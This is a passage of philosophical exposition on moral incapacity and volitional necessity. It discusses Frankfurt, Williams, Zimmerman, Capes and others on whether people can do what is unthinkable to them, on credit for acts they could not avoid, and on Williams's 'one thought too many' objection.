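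Frankfurt says only that "certain choices" must be out of the question for a rational person, and he does not say how to tell which ones. So it does not follow that the woman questioned by the police ought never to have considered giving up her friend. The scratched finger is so extreme a case that we don't need a rule to classify it, but a man who would let a stranger's house burn down to save his own garden shed is harder to classify.

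Frankfurt explains volitional rationality by comparing it with logic. The laws of logic limit what we can conceive, and someone who supposes that a contradiction might be true goes beyond those limits. The will also has limits, and someone who regards destroying the world as a genuine option goes beyond them. The two kinds of limit differ, however. We can't conceive of a square circle, but we can easily imagine Hume's man, whose choice is conceivable but unthinkable. And the truths of logic could not have been otherwise, while the limits of the will depend on how human beings happen to be.

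Frankfurt thinks nearly everyone shares some of these limits. People can't help caring about staying alive, having some contact with others, and avoiding crippling injury, chronic suffering and endless boredom. They can still give up any of these for the sake of something else, as a hermit may choose isolation in order to pray. But someone who wanted isolation or boredom for its own sake would be unintelligible to us. From our point of view, his will is "deformed", and we could not argue him out of it, though Frankfurt does not think he has overlooked anything or made a mistake.

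Frankfurt and Williams disagree about what gives people reason to go on living. Williams held that a person's projects do. Frankfurt thinks this is true only of people who are seriously depressed. He thinks the rest of us already intend to go on living, and look for worthwhile projects because we would prefer not to be bored. In his view, we love living, probably because of natural selection, and this love gives us reasons even though it isn't itself based on reasons.

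### Does the finger matter less, or do we only care about it less?

A simpler explanation of what is wrong with Hume's man is that he fails to see that billions of lives matter more than a finger. Frankfurt calls this view normative realism. It holds that some things are important in themselves and give people reasons whether or not anyone cares about them. On this view, a person finds an act impossible to will because they recognise an overwhelming reason against it. Moreau's account of character is similar, since it holds that the woman's friend gives her a reason that doesn't depend on her loyalty.

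Frankfurt objects that realists seldom explain how we come to recognise such reasons. He also argues that nothing can be important in itself. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since many differences are trivial. Suppose a vaccine is due on Tuesday. Its arrival that day is important if a delay means that children will fall ill, and if their falling ill is important. But we can then ask whether their falling ill is important, and so on. Frankfurt thinks the questions stop only when we reach something that somebody cares about.

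A realist can reply that they stop at the children's suffering, which is bad in itself and does not need to make any further difference to be important. Frankfurt's argument shows that importance has to start somewhere, but not that it has to start with what people care about.

Frankfurt also argues from how we react to wrongdoing. We don't respond to people who behave badly as we respond to people who reason badly. If moral rules were requirements of reason, like the rules of logic, a wrongdoer would be a kind of fool, and we would learn nothing about a person's character from their following the rules. Frankfurt concludes that something besides reason must explain why morality has authority. His argument counts against the view that immorality is a logical error, but a realist need not hold that view. She could say that Hume's man fails to respond to other people's suffering, which is a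 worse failing than a bad inference and shows a great deal about his character.

Frankfurt thinks people can't make things important or unimportant at will. They can't choose what they love, and they can be mistaken about what they love. "The will is a thing as real as any reality outside us", he says. He regards the limits of the will as objective in the sense that we can't control them, although they are in our minds. In his view, moral rules express what people who share certain basic concerns can't help caring about. The rules seem to hold independently of us because we project the necessity in our own wills onto the world.

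Moreau's complaint against Williams also applies to Frankfurt. The woman takes her "can't" to come from her friend's trust, while Frankfurt says it comes from her will. Unlike a realist, he therefore has to say that she is partly mistaken about its source.

Frankfurt also accepts that some conflicts may have no rational solution. Two groups may each love something that requires them to destroy what the other loves, without either being defective or mistaken. They may then have no option except "to separate or to slug it out". He considers this a fact of life, not a weakness in his theory. But it means that his account of volitional rationality gives no independent standard for judging between commitments, including wicked ones, as long as the people who have them share the basic human concerns.

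### The lover and the addict

Frankfurt distinguishes love from compulsion, though both can make an act impossible. The unwilling addict can't stop because her addiction forces itself on her from outside her will. The mother can't let go of her child because of her love, which is part of her will. The necessities of love may therefore be "irresistible, but they are not coercive".

He adds that a wholehearted lover can't help being wholehearted. The smoker who wants to quit would take a pill that ended any attachment overnight, but a father who wholeheartedly loves his son could not bring himself to take it. This second inability would not bother him either. He has no wish to be free of his love, so nothing in him could move him to try to end it. Steinberg's woman, who would refuse to undergo hypnosis for money, is in the same position.

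But a smoker who can't stop may also endorse her craving, have no wish to oppose it, and refuse the pill. Frankfurt could say that her approval does not sustain the craving, since she would still crave cigarettes if she decided she wanted to quit. A lover's wholeheartedness, by contrast, is part of what makes his love binding. This difference is real, but it depends on what Frankfurt means by wholehearted love. A father who turned against his love for his son would, by definition, no longer love him wholeheartedly. He might still be just as unable to abandon him, and then he would look more like the smoker.

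Frankfurt acknowledges that most people are more divided than this, and often so ambivalent that the most we can say is that part of them loves something and part of them does not. To keep his discussion simple, he stipulates that lovers are never in conflict. The mother who decides on adoption and then can't go through with it is plainly in conflict, so she does not meet this condition. The father with the pill does meet it, but his will never conflicts with his judgement.

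### Which side is the mother on?

Gary Watson examined Frankfurt's idea in "Volitional Necessities", a paper for a 2002 volume on Frankfurt's work. According to Perring's review of Watson's collected essays, *Agency and Answerability*, the paper's main conclusion is that people have three sources of motivation. Some motives, such as cravings, have force regardless of what a person cares about or endorses. Others come from what she cares about, and a third kind comes from what she values or endorses as a project, principle or end. These motives can conflict, so people can have several kinds of inner struggle.

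Watson's distinction helps to show why the mother's case is unclear. She endorses the adoption but cares about keeping her child. If what she cares about makes up her will, as Frankfurt thinks, then she herself is refusing to hand the child over. If her own position is instead the one she endorses, then her attachment has overcome her, much as the craving overcomes the unwilling addict. Perhaps she was also exhausted and frightened that morning, and would have handed the child over a week later. In that case neither her love nor her principles need explain her failure, which was closer to a panic attack than to a volitional necessity.

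Frankfurt replied that Watson's account of agency is too evaluative, and that people do not always need to evaluate their desires. Perring doubts that Watson holds such an intellectual view of action. Frankfurt's reply fits most parents, who look after their children without first asking whether it is worthwhile. It is less helpful with the mother, because she did evaluate her options and reached a conclusion. How she feels afterwards may be better evidence. If she is relieved that she couldn't do it, she seems to have discovered what she wanted all along, but if she is still ashamed a year later, it is more natural to say that something overpowered her.

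Looking back in this way still relies on her endorsement, and it is not obvious why endorsement should have any special authority. Suppose the woman whose friend is in hiding is tempted by a reward, but wants to be moved by her loyalty instead. This higher-order desire is supposed to make the loyalty her own and the greed foreign to her, but it is just another desire she happens to have. If it counts as hers only because a further desire supports it, that further desire needs support too, and so on without end.

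Helm's *Freedom of the Heart* describes how Frankfurt tries to stop this regress. The woman doesn't need a further desire as long as she is satisfied with the one she has, which means she has no tendency to change it. But a person may lack this tendency because she is apathetic, so Frankfurt also requires her to endorse her lack of it when she reflects on herself. This excludes apathy but brings endorsement back into the explanation.

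Helm thinks Frankfurt's conditions for caring are wrong because endorsement is neither sufficient nor necessary for caring. A man may wholeheartedly want to be moved by the plight of famine victims in a distant country and still not care about them. A father whose child has rejected him may care deeply and wish he didn't. And a traditional housewife may take great pride in a well-run home without ever having considered whether this is what she wants.

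Helm proposes that to care about something is to have a consistent pattern of emotions and desires about it. The woman is afraid when a police car slows down outside, relieved when it drives on, and angry when she hears that someone else has informed. Together these emotions prove that she cares about her friend, though no single one would. They count as caring without a higher-order desire, so Helm's account avoids the regress. But it also implies that the rejected father's love is real even though he is not wholeheartedly behind it, so Frankfurt can't use wholeheartedness to separate all love from compulsion.

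Another way to stop the regress is to make endorsement depend on caring. Cuypers (2000), in *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism*, argues that people can really identify with something by an act of will only if they already identify with some things by caring about them, and that caring requires no such act. The woman can side with her loyalty because she already cares about her friend. The explanation then ends with a fact about her that she did not choose. Jech thinks this undermines Frankfurt's account of disowned desires. He argues that if caring is the foundation of practical reason, disowning a desire is little more than self-deception. The woman can call her greed an intruder, but her only grounds are the other things she cares about. If she cares about money too, she has the same kind of grounds for calling those other cares intruders.

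Frankfurt would agree that endorsement rests on a fact about the person. He says the basic question is what she does in fact care about, because she can't work out what she should care about without starting from something. Once she knows herself and the things she loves as well as she can, he says, "There is nothing else to get right." He compares himself with Descartes, who could not rely on reason until he was confident in what his own mind could not help accepting. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people largely agree about which inferences they can't help accepting but love very different things, and being unable to stop loving something is poor evidence that it is worth loving.

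### How the limits change

Frankfurt thinks that the necessities common to all rational people never change. For example, no rational person comes to want misery for its own sake. He thinks the more personal necessities do change ("love comes and it goes"), because they depend on someone's experience and circumstances.

Cuypers therefore notes that the necessities of a person's will bind her absolutely at any given time, although they may be different ten years later. He also thinks that she betrays herself if she breaks free of something she cares about. He mentions codes of honour, such as those of the samurai and the Mafia, under which betraying the code also destroys a person's identity and makes suicide almost inevitable. Ajax fits this description, except that he never meant to disgrace himself.

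But if a wholehearted lover can't bring himself to weaken his love, the change has to start with something other than a decision to stop loving. He may learn more about what he loves and find that it isn't what he thought. Or he may discover that two of his loves conflict. Frankfurt gives the example of someone who cares about both worldly success and peace of mind, and notices that pursuing one gets in the way of the other. Altshuler's embezzler stopped being wholehearted in this way when he noticed how much the orphans needed the money.

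Once he has such a reservation, he can begin trying to change what he cares about. Helm imagines Martin, an executive who is devoted to his career and finds it a chore to spend time with his wife and children. Martin can see that he is missing something, but he feels no great loss. He resolves to start caring about their interests. He can't do this just by willing it, but he can make himself go to his daughter's soccer games, and with luck he will start to mind when he misses one. Helm concludes that people can use their wills to change what they care about, and that Frankfurt has trouble explaining this because he treats what a person wills and what she cares about as the same thing.

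Zimmerman observes that Connie, too, could gradually harden herself against screaming children until she could walk past one. She has the power to do this in the sense that she would succeed if she tried. On Frankfurt's view, however, she could not bring herself to try while she was wholeheartedly compassionate. She would first have to find some fault with her compassion, perhaps because it had kept her awake too often during years as an ambulance driver.

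## Can a person do what is unthinkable to her, and does she earn credit for not doing it?

People sometimes do things that they sincerely said they could never do. A man who said he could never hit a child hits one, or a woman who said she could never inform on a friend does so. A sceptic may conclude that "I can't" only ever meant "I won't". Whether the sceptic is right affects how much credit people deserve. It makes sense to praise Connie for stopping for the bleeding child if she could have walked past, but it is less clear what there is to praise if she couldn't.

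Some people do what they had thought unthinkable, which does not prove that everyone can. Those people may have been wrong about themselves, or may have changed. But if informing on a friend is itself taken as proof that a person never had the incapacity, then nothing anyone does could count against the existence of moral incapacities. Defenders of moral incapacity need an independent reason to think that a healthy person whom nobody is restraining might be unable to do something.

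### The pears and the beer

Augustine confessed that he stole pears because he found the theft wholly indefensible. Zimmerman asks whether Augustine thereby did something unthinkable. Perhaps he did not, since the wrongness of the theft attracted him. A clearer test case would be someone who finds an act indefensible and has no desire to do it.

Van Inwagen argues that a person can't do what is unthinkable to her. He imagines a man who has done something he had called reprehensible. Asked why, the man answers that he thought it reprehensible the whole time, never had the least desire to do it, and did it anyway. Van Inwagen finds this "absolutely impossible". He also argues that whenever it is obvious to a person what to do, she can't do anything else. She would then have free will only when duty conflicts with inclination, when her options are evenly balanced, or when she can't compare them.

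Zimmerman thinks that people are free far more often than this. In his view, the man acted irrationally and nobody could rationally explain what he did, but it doesn't follow that the man couldn't do it. Zimmerman takes the existentialists' writings as evidence that such an act is at least conceivable.

Zimmerman makes a similar reply to Stump, who holds that a person can will only what her intellect can present as good. On this account, Ruth can't leave Naomi because her intellect can't present leaving as good. Ruth does see some advantages in leaving, so Zimmerman takes "good" to mean good all things considered. But he can't at present see drinking a six-pack of beer as good in this sense, and he could surely drink one. The example shows that judging an act a bad idea does not make it impossible. It shows less about Ruth, who has much stronger objections to leaving Naomi than Zimmerman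 has to drinking the beer.

Zimmerman does accept one way in which believing "I can't" could make it true. Nobody can intentionally do what he believes he cannot do, because he could not decide to do it. So if Luther literally believed that he couldn't recant, he couldn't, at least not on purpose. Zimmerman avoids this conclusion by doubting that Luther meant his words literally. Even if Luther did, a sceptic could remove this kind of inability by arguing him out of the belief.

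### Five dollars to jump out of a window

In *Unavoidable Actions*, Capes offers a better defence of "cannot" by distinguishing a general ability from an in-the-moment ability. A concert pianist who is asleep still knows how to play, so she keeps the general ability, but she cannot play just then. Even if there is a piano beside the bed, her own condition prevents her from playing.

Capes thinks that a person's motives can have the same effect. Suppose someone offers him five dollars to jump from a tenth-storey window onto an empty car park within the next minute. He has no motive that he would act on, and nothing he could tell himself in that time would give him one. Since he can't jump intentionally without such a motive, and can't acquire one in time, he can't jump. He might jump if the building were on fire or if someone were threatening his family, but that doesn't mean he could do it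 now for five dollars.

Capes's main example is a mother who runs into a burning house to save her two children. It never occurs to her not to. She intends to run in, she has no motive to hold back, and Capes stipulates that nothing could change this in time. The philosopher Maria Alvarez objects that the mother was able to hold back and lacked only a motive, since she would have held back if someone had told her that running in would make her children more likely to die. Capes replies with the example of a student who needs a library book to finish an assignment by tomorrow. The student would finish if someone gave him the book, but if another reader has borrowed it and nobody will give it to him, he can't finish.

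Connie is like the mother. She has the general ability to walk past a child, because she can walk and look away. But if she had no motive to walk past, and nothing on Main Street could have given her one in time, she lacked the ability to do it then. A sceptic who insists that she could have walked past may mean only that she had the general ability.

The argument depends on Capes's assumption that if the mother had deliberately held back, something would have to explain why. Zimmerman rejects this assumption, holding that an intentional act might have no rational explanation. Capes's view seems safer here, because if Connie could have walked past only by doing something that made no sense even to her, it is hard to see how she could have set about it.

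A more serious limitation is that Capes's argument covers only people who have no motive to do what they find unthinkable. Ruth knew all the arguments for leaving, and the woman whose friend is in hiding wants very much to stay out of prison. Both already have a motive, so neither would need to acquire one. To prove that they couldn't act on it, we would have to know that it could not have become strong enough in time. Capes leaves open how often people are unable to change their motives.

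### Acting on what should never count

Steinberg's *Unthinkable actions* focuses on what a person judges, while Capes focuses on what she can do at a given moment. Steinberg describes an unthinkable act as one that crosses "a line that one's conscience cannot allow crossing". This line is the person's judgement that she should never treat any consideration as a reason for the act. He proposes two tests for a theory of the unthinkable and argues that his own passes both.

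Steinberg calls one of his requirements "Failure". A theory must allow that a person could conceivably do what is unthinkable to her, and it must explain what is special about this failure, especially compared with akrasia. Suppose the woman tells the police where her friend is in order to stay out of prison. If she thought that avoiding prison was a good reason to tell, but a weaker one than her friend's trust, she is akratic, because she let a legitimate reason influence her more than she thought it should. If telling was unthinkable to her in Steinberg's sense, she had judged that nothing should count as a reason to tell, but she let avoiding prison count as one. She might say afterwards that she doesn't understand how she could even have considered telling, whereas an akratic woman might say that she had been weak.

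Steinberg's other test, "Incapacity", requires distinguishing the unthinkable from intense aversion. Someone who is terrified of spiders may be unable to pick one up, but she would agree that there could be good reasons to do so, such as getting it away from a baby. Touching spiders would be unthinkable to her only if she had judged that nothing should count in favour of it, and she has not.

Steinberg's definition separates these cases well, but what it counts as unthinkable is not always what a person can't do. A smoker might judge that nothing should ever count as a reason to smoke, and still smoke after every meal. Smoking is unthinkable to her by this definition, yet she does it. The revolutionary couldn't pull the trigger, but shooting was not unthinkable to him, since he thought there were excellent reasons to do it. Capes can't jump for five dollars, but jumping is not unthinkable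 to him either, because he would accept a fire as a reason to jump.

The word "never" also means that it matters how we describe an act. Connie would presumably leave the boy if a second child were bleeding more heavily across the street, so she does think something could count as a reason to leave him. For the definition to fit her, the unthinkable act must be narrower, such as ignoring a hurt child when nobody else needs her more.

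Steinberg allows that people can do what is unthinkable to them and Frankfurt denies it, but they don't contradict each other, because they use "unthinkable" in different senses. Steinberg means an act that a person has ruled out by her own judgement, while Frankfurt means one that she can't bring herself to will. A sceptic could accept Steinberg's claim and dispute only Frankfurt's.

### Agamemnon at Aulis

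Some people do what is unthinkable to them because every option they have is unthinkable. In Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*, the goddess Artemis has sent bad weather to stop the Greek fleet at Aulis from sailing for Troy. A prophet announces that the fleet can sail only if its commander, Agamemnon, sacrifices his daughter Iphigeneia. In Williams's retelling in *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Agamemnon considers the horror of killing her, and then his responsibilities to the expedition. He asks, "How could I become a deserter?" and kills her.

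Williams thinks Agamemnon would have committed a grave wrong whatever he did, but many philosophers deny that this is possible. Fives (2024) sets out their argument in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*. If Agamemnon ought to kill his daughter and also ought not to, then he ought to do both, and nobody can have an obligation to do the impossible. The argument depends on the extra principle that a person with two obligations is obliged to fulfil both together. Williams rejects this principle, so he can say that each obligation is real although Agamemnon can fulfil only one.

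A person can more easily have two conflicting obligations than two conflicting moral incapacities. If Agamemnon intentionally killed his daughter, he was able to, so he had no moral incapacity to kill her at that moment, however much the killing horrified him. If he did not kill her, he might have had both incapacities, because a moral incapacity covers only what a person does intentionally. He might have been unable to choose either to kill her or to desert his men, and have sat in his tent until the army gave up and went home. He would then have failed his men without deciding to desert them.

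On Steinberg's definition, both acts could have been unthinkable to Agamemnon. He would have judged that nothing should count as a reason to kill Iphigeneia or as a reason to desert. He could not then consistently treat the shame of desertion as a reason to kill her, or her life as a reason to desert. Whichever he chose, he would have acted for a reason he thought he should never act on.

Agamemnon killed Iphigeneia in a frenzy. In Smyth's 1926 translation of Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, he "donned the yoke of Necessity" and then "hardened his heart to sacrifice his daughter". Williams stresses that the frenzy came after the decision and did not cause it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks that Aeschylus wants us to blame Agamemnon for the frenzy. On her reading, he may have had to decide to kill his daughter, but he should not have gone on to want it. Williams finds no such blame in the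 text, and suggests that Agamemnon may have needed his rage to kill her at all, since it is probably hard to use the knife on one's daughter "while wringing one's hands".

If Williams is right about the rage, people may sometimes do what was unthinkable to them by getting into a state in which it is no longer unthinkable. If Connie hardened herself until she could walk past a screaming child, that would not show that she could have done so before. So when someone does what she had said she could not do, we need to know what state she was in at the time and whether she would have recognised herself in it.

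Critics have also found a contradiction in the scene, because Aeschylus has Agamemnon both make a decision and act under necessity. Denys Page, for example, wrote that he could not see how to reconcile the two. Williams replies that Page misread the verb. Agamemnon actively puts on the harness of necessity, as a soldier puts on armour. Artemis created the situation, but Agamemnon decided what to do in it. On this reading, a person can truthfully say that he had to do something and still be the one who did it.

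### Jones, Black and the missing alternative

Whether someone who had to act can deserve praise or blame is a further question. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against what he called the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. He thought the principle seemed obvious because people have in mind cases like hypnosis and coercion, in which the same thing makes a person act and leaves him no alternative. In Frankfurt's counterexample, what leaves the person no alternative is not what makes him act.

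In Capes's version of Frankfurt's example, Jones is deciding whether to kill Smith. Black wants him to do it and can tell what he is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it anyway, perhaps with a potion or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, but Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's presence made no difference to what he did or why.

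Some critics doubt that Black could take away Jones's alternative. Alvarez and the philosopher Helen Steward argue that if Black took over Jones's brain, the resulting movements might not be Jones's action. In that case Jones could have avoided the action he actually performed. Capes answers with a version in which Jones already intends to kill Smith and Black doesn't initiate the action. If Jones hesitates, Black will deactivate the neural pathways through which he might acquire a strong enough motive to stop. Jones would then carry out his own plan, but he would be as unable to change his motives as the mother outside the burning house.

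If the counterexample works, Connie does not lose her claim to credit merely because she couldn't have walked past. Zimmerman agrees with Frankfurt that the principle is false, but argues that Connie is not responsible for stopping if she really couldn't have walked past.

### Did compassion force Connie to stop?

Zimmerman's argument depends on a difference between Connie and Jones. Black took no part in the killing, but Connie's compassion is supposed to have made it impossible for her to walk past, and it is also why she stopped.

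In a similar case, van Inwagen imagines seeing a mugging from his window and deciding not to call the police because he doesn't want to get involved. Unknown to him, his telephone is out of order. Van Inwagen thinks he is not responsible for failing to call, though he may be responsible for failing to try. Zimmerman disagrees. The telephone really was broken, whereas Black only stood ready to step in, but van Inwagen still wouldn't have called if the telephone had worked, just as Jones would have done the same thing without Black. Connie, however, might have walked on with the other pedestrians if she had lacked compassion.

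Zimmerman then argues that Connie is responsible for stopping only if she stopped freely, and that she stopped freely only if nothing forced her to. He adds that if her compassion made her unable to walk past, it forced her to stop, and he concludes that she is not responsible for stopping. He does not assume that a responsible person must have had an alternative.

Frankfurt, Wolf and Stump would all say that someone like Connie is responsible. Frankfurt's reason is that Connie does what she wills and has the will she wants.

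Wolf's example is a swimmer who sees a child drowning and finds it unthinkable not to save her. He is "urged by Reason" to save the child, in a phrase that Zimmerman quotes, and Wolf thinks that this leaves him unable to choose otherwise. Wolf still gives him credit, because responsibility requires only the freedom to act on choices made in the presence of Reason. Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, holds that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can be free and responsible even if she could not have done otherwise, but someone who does wrong is responsible only if he could have. A bystander who was truly unable to help the child would therefore not deserve blame.

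Wolf's view explains why the swimmer's inability seems harmless. He responds correctly to the child's danger, and the power to respond incorrectly would not improve him. But her view of blame conflicts with the example of Jones. If Jones kills Smith for his own reasons while Black merely watches, it seems right to blame him, although he could not have done otherwise.

Stump says that Ruth freely stays with Naomi, even though Ruth can't see leaving her as good. Like Frankfurt and Wolf, Stump distinguishes irresistible impulses that people identify with, such as Connie's, from those they don't, such as the fear that keeps an agoraphobic man at home.

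### Does it help to welcome the impulse?

Zimmerman accepts that this difference matters, but he does not see how it could make Connie free. An irresistible impulse is just as forceful when a person welcomes it. We might compare her to a man being carried out to sea by a river. If he happens to want to go there, he is luckier than a man who wants to reach the bank, but the river is still carrying him.

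Zimmerman then offers Frankfurt, Wolf and Stump a better argument. The agoraphobic man stays indoors against his will, so only the irresistible strength of his fear can explain why he does. Connie would have helped even if she had been able to resist her desire to help. So her desire explains what she did, but the fact that it was irresistible does not. Zimmerman calls this "quasi-overdetermination" and says he will accept that Connie acted freely if the idea is coherent. He doubts that it is, because if a desire explains an action, its strength should be part of the explanation, and an irresistible desire is presumably a very strong one.

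Some invented numbers help answer this doubt. Suppose Connie's desire to help has strength 100, and the strongest opposing desire she could have felt on that street has strength 60. Her desire is therefore irresistible. But the opposing desire she actually felt had strength 0, so a desire of strength 5 would also have made her run to the child. The strength of her desire helps explain why she ran, since she would not have run if it had been 0. But she did not need a desire stronger than 60, so it made no difference that her desire was irresistible.

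Suppose the woman whose friend is in hiding is as frightened of prison as she could be, so that her desire to tell the police actually reaches 60. Only an irresistible loyalty could then have kept her quiet, so the fact that it was irresistible helps explain her silence. On Zimmerman's view she would deserve no credit for that silence, while Connie, who was not even tempted, might deserve some for stopping, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

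Frankfurt suggests a less demanding standard at the end of his 1969 paper, where he replaces the principle of alternate possibilities with one on which a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it "only because he could not have done otherwise". Frankfurt allows that a person's inability to do otherwise may be part of the reason why he acted, as long as he also acted because he really wanted to. The woman meets this condition because she kept quiet out of loyalty to her friend. The man in the river does not meet it, because although he wants to reach the sea, he would get there whatever he wanted, and Frankfurt adds that merely wanting the result is not enough.

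It is unclear how to apply this standard when a person has no alternative because of what she wants. Frankfurt would say that Connie, in acting from compassion, did what she really wanted to do, and Zimmerman would say that the same compassion forced her.

Zimmerman also argues that nobody can decide to do something he already believes he can't avoid. For instance, a prisoner who knows he can't escape can't decide to stay. So if Connie believed she couldn't walk past, she did not stop intentionally, let alone freely. Ironically, anyone who learns from Frankfurt that she can't do what she finds unthinkable would then lose the freedom he attributes to her.

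Williams discusses a similar puzzle in *Shame and Necessity*. In another of Aeschylus's plays, Eteocles goes out to fight his brother, knowing that their father's curse has made the fight inevitable. Williams agrees that nobody can coherently decide to do something on the ground that the gods have already fixed that he will. But Eteocles has other reasons to fight, including justice and honour, and he need not count the curse among them. Connie, too, runs to the child because he is bleeding, not because she has noticed that she can't help it.

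The order of events also matters. The prisoner already knows that he can't leave when he considers whether to stay, but the woman comes to believe that she can't tell the police only by deliberating about whether to tell them. Zimmerman's point does apply when the police come back a week later, because by then she takes it for granted that she can't tell them and has nothing left to decide. It would be strange, though, to credit her for her silence the first time but not the second.

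### Admiring someone without giving her credit

Zimmerman finds Connie admirable for having compassion and for acting on it, even if it forced her to stop. He denies only that she would then be "laudable", by which he means responsible in a way that earns her credit. Mark Twain made a similar distinction when he joked that he was morally superior to George Washington because Washington couldn't tell a lie, while Twain could but didn't.

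Some philosophers think this distinction unnecessary. Eugene Schlossberger holds that being morally responsible just means being open to moral evaluation, whether or not one acted freely. Zimmerman replies with the example of a sadist who can't control his cruel impulses. We may call him a moral monster and lock him up to protect others, but Zimmerman thinks he does not deserve punishment and is innocent in a way that a sadist who could control himself is not. If responsibility were only openness to moral evaluation, we could not explain this difference.

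The distinction is easier to accept in the sadist's case than in Connie's because it matters more there. Punishing someone who does not deserve it is unjust, but giving Connie a medal she hasn't earned does not wrong her. Zimmerman concedes that an undeserved reward would not be an injustice of the same kind, and insists only that she would not deserve it.

Williams would probably object to the idea that Connie's compassion could force her. In *Shame and Necessity* he discusses the worry that a person who merely grew up with her values is no freer than if someone had brainwashed her. He asks who there was to brainwash. A child's upbringing helps to make her the person she is, so she has no finished self beforehand for it to overpower. Similarly, if we set aside Connie's compassion and everything else she cares about, it is hard to see who is left for her compassion to force.

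But the sadist's cruelty may be just as deeply part of him. If Connie deserves credit because her compassion is part of who she is, he seems to deserve blame for the same reason. Wolf can avoid this result because she does not blame people who could not have done otherwise. Someone who relies only on the thought that character belongs to the self has to accept that the sadist deserves blame or find another way to excuse him.

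Connie might also have earned some credit earlier. Zimmerman says that she might be indirectly responsible for stopping if she had freely and deliberately made herself into someone who could not ignore a child in need. Few people form their characters so deliberately, but many, like the woman who kept a friend's secret at school, have made smaller choices that helped shape their characters.

Zimmerman leaves open whether people can do what they find unthinkable. If they can't, they are not responsible for refraining, except perhaps in cases of quasi-overdetermination. He sympathizes with the legal philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who asks whether people don't take pride in believing they can freely do evil. If Connie could have walked past the boy, she may deserve credit for stopping, but Zimmerman adds that her motive matters too. He does not see why she should get any moral credit if she ran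 to the boy without believing that it would be wrong to ignore him.

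## What is wrong with having "one thought too many"?

A man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning, but not both. The two are in equal danger, and he can save either at no risk to himself. The American legal philosopher Charles Fried raised this case in *An Anatomy of Values* (1970) because it was awkward for his own theory. He had argued that nobody may favour a person simply because of who that person is. Taken strictly, this seems to require the man to treat the two equally, perhaps by flipping a coin, which Fried thought absurd. Smyth (2018), in *Integration and Authority*, imagines the case from the wife's point of view. She is confident that her husband will rescue her until she remembers that he was reading Kantian moral philosophy at breakfast, and then sees him take a coin out of his pocket.

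Fried looked for a reason why the man could save his wife without tossing a coin. As the philosopher Daniel Callcut explains it, Fried suggested that chance had already been involved, since the stranger's spouse could just as easily have been the one on deck. Saving the wife is therefore no more unfair than holding a lottery. This gives the right answer, but it is strange that being married to the rescuer now matters only in the way that winning a coin toss would.

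Williams replied in "Persons, Character and Morality", an essay in his collection *Moral Luck* (1981). He was struck that Fried thought the rescue needed a defence. In the passage that Smyth quotes, Williams says that the fact that she was his wife should "silence comment". If the man also thinks that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations of this kind, he has "one thought too many". His wife, for one, might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough.

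The remark is part of Williams's wider attack on moral theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he rejected the assumption that every particular obligation must be an instance of a general one. Someone who can't see why this man should rescue his wife is unlikely to be helped by learning that husbands in general should rescue theirs.

But it is not obvious what Williams was objecting to. He might have meant that the man should not be thinking about permission while his wife is drowning, or that permission should play no part in what moves him. He might also have meant that the man's commitment to her should not depend on moral permission.

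### Thinking during the rescue

A man who stops on deck to consider whether he may save his wife wastes time, and she might resent the pause even if he then dived in. Few moral theorists would disagree, because a theory can explain what makes an act right without requiring anyone to think about it while acting. Smyth compares two kinds of skill. A pilot must consciously go through a checklist before take-off, however experienced she is, because a mistake would be so serious. A tennis player who tried to apply the theory of tennis during a match would probably lose. Kantians can say that rescuing one's wife is more like tennis.

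Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, can say the same. Peter Railton, whose essay "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" Callcut cites, distinguishes what makes an act right from how a person should deliberate. Someone who always calculated the results of his acts would probably be a worse husband and friend, and the results would be worse too, so a consequentialist has a good reason not to calculate. In Philip Pettit's version, which Smyth mentions, a person uses consequentialist reasoning only when something in the situation suggests that it may be needed. The husband might start to do so if he noticed that the stranger was holding two small children.

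The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that Williams's charge still applies to any utilitarian theory that connects its standard of rightness to deliberation. A utilitarian could separate the two completely, but a standard that never affects anyone's deliberation is little help to someone who wants to know what to do.

But Williams can't have had only lack of time in mind. Smyth imagines giving the husband sixty seconds to decide. He would spend them in anguish, still feeling that he must save his wife because she is his wife. He would have time to ask whether he was allowed to save her, but the question would be no more natural.

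### Duty as a limit in the background

Suppose the man dives in immediately, but later admits that he did it mainly because a husband ought to. His wife would be glad to be alive, but might still have hoped for a different reason. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman tries to explain how duty can govern what he does without being his motive. As Smyth reports, she distinguishes primary motives, which move a person to act, from secondary motives, which only limit what he is prepared to do. In one of her examples, a father buys his daughter a bicycle because she wants one, but a secondary motive, economy, keeps him from considering the most expensive models.

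In the rescue, love is the husband's primary motive and duty is his secondary one. He dives in because he loves his wife, but he would not have done so if the principle he was acting on had failed Kant's test, which asks whether one could will that everyone act on it. Callcut quotes another Kantian, Marcia Baron, on the general idea. A person who acts from duty has a condition "always at hand (though not always in one's thoughts)", which is that she would not do this if it were morally wrong.

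This is a good answer to the complaint about motive. Duty is like Black in Frankfurt's example, who is ready to step in but never has to. We can explain why the husband saved his wife without mentioning duty.

Callcut wonders whether a Kantian should be satisfied with so little. If the husband never asks whether he may leave the stranger to drown, we can fairly ask what the stranger's life means to him, and perhaps a more conscientious man would check. A Kantian could reply that the husband settled the question long ago, much as someone who has decided never to drive after drinking doesn't have to reconsider at every party.

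### If saving her were wrong

Baron's condition makes no difference as long as saving the wife is permissible. Callcut therefore changes the case so that it isn't. The husband is now the captain of the ship, and he can save either his wife or a group of strangers stranded nearby. A captain has a duty to treat his passengers fairly, so Callcut assumes that he may not put his wife ahead of all the others. If the captain meets Baron's condition, he will leave her. Callcut finds it neither realistic nor attractive to suppose that love goes only as far as morality permits, though he doesn't think love commits people to doing just anything. Williams accepted that there would be conflicts, writing that deep attachments "run the risk of offending against" the impartial view.

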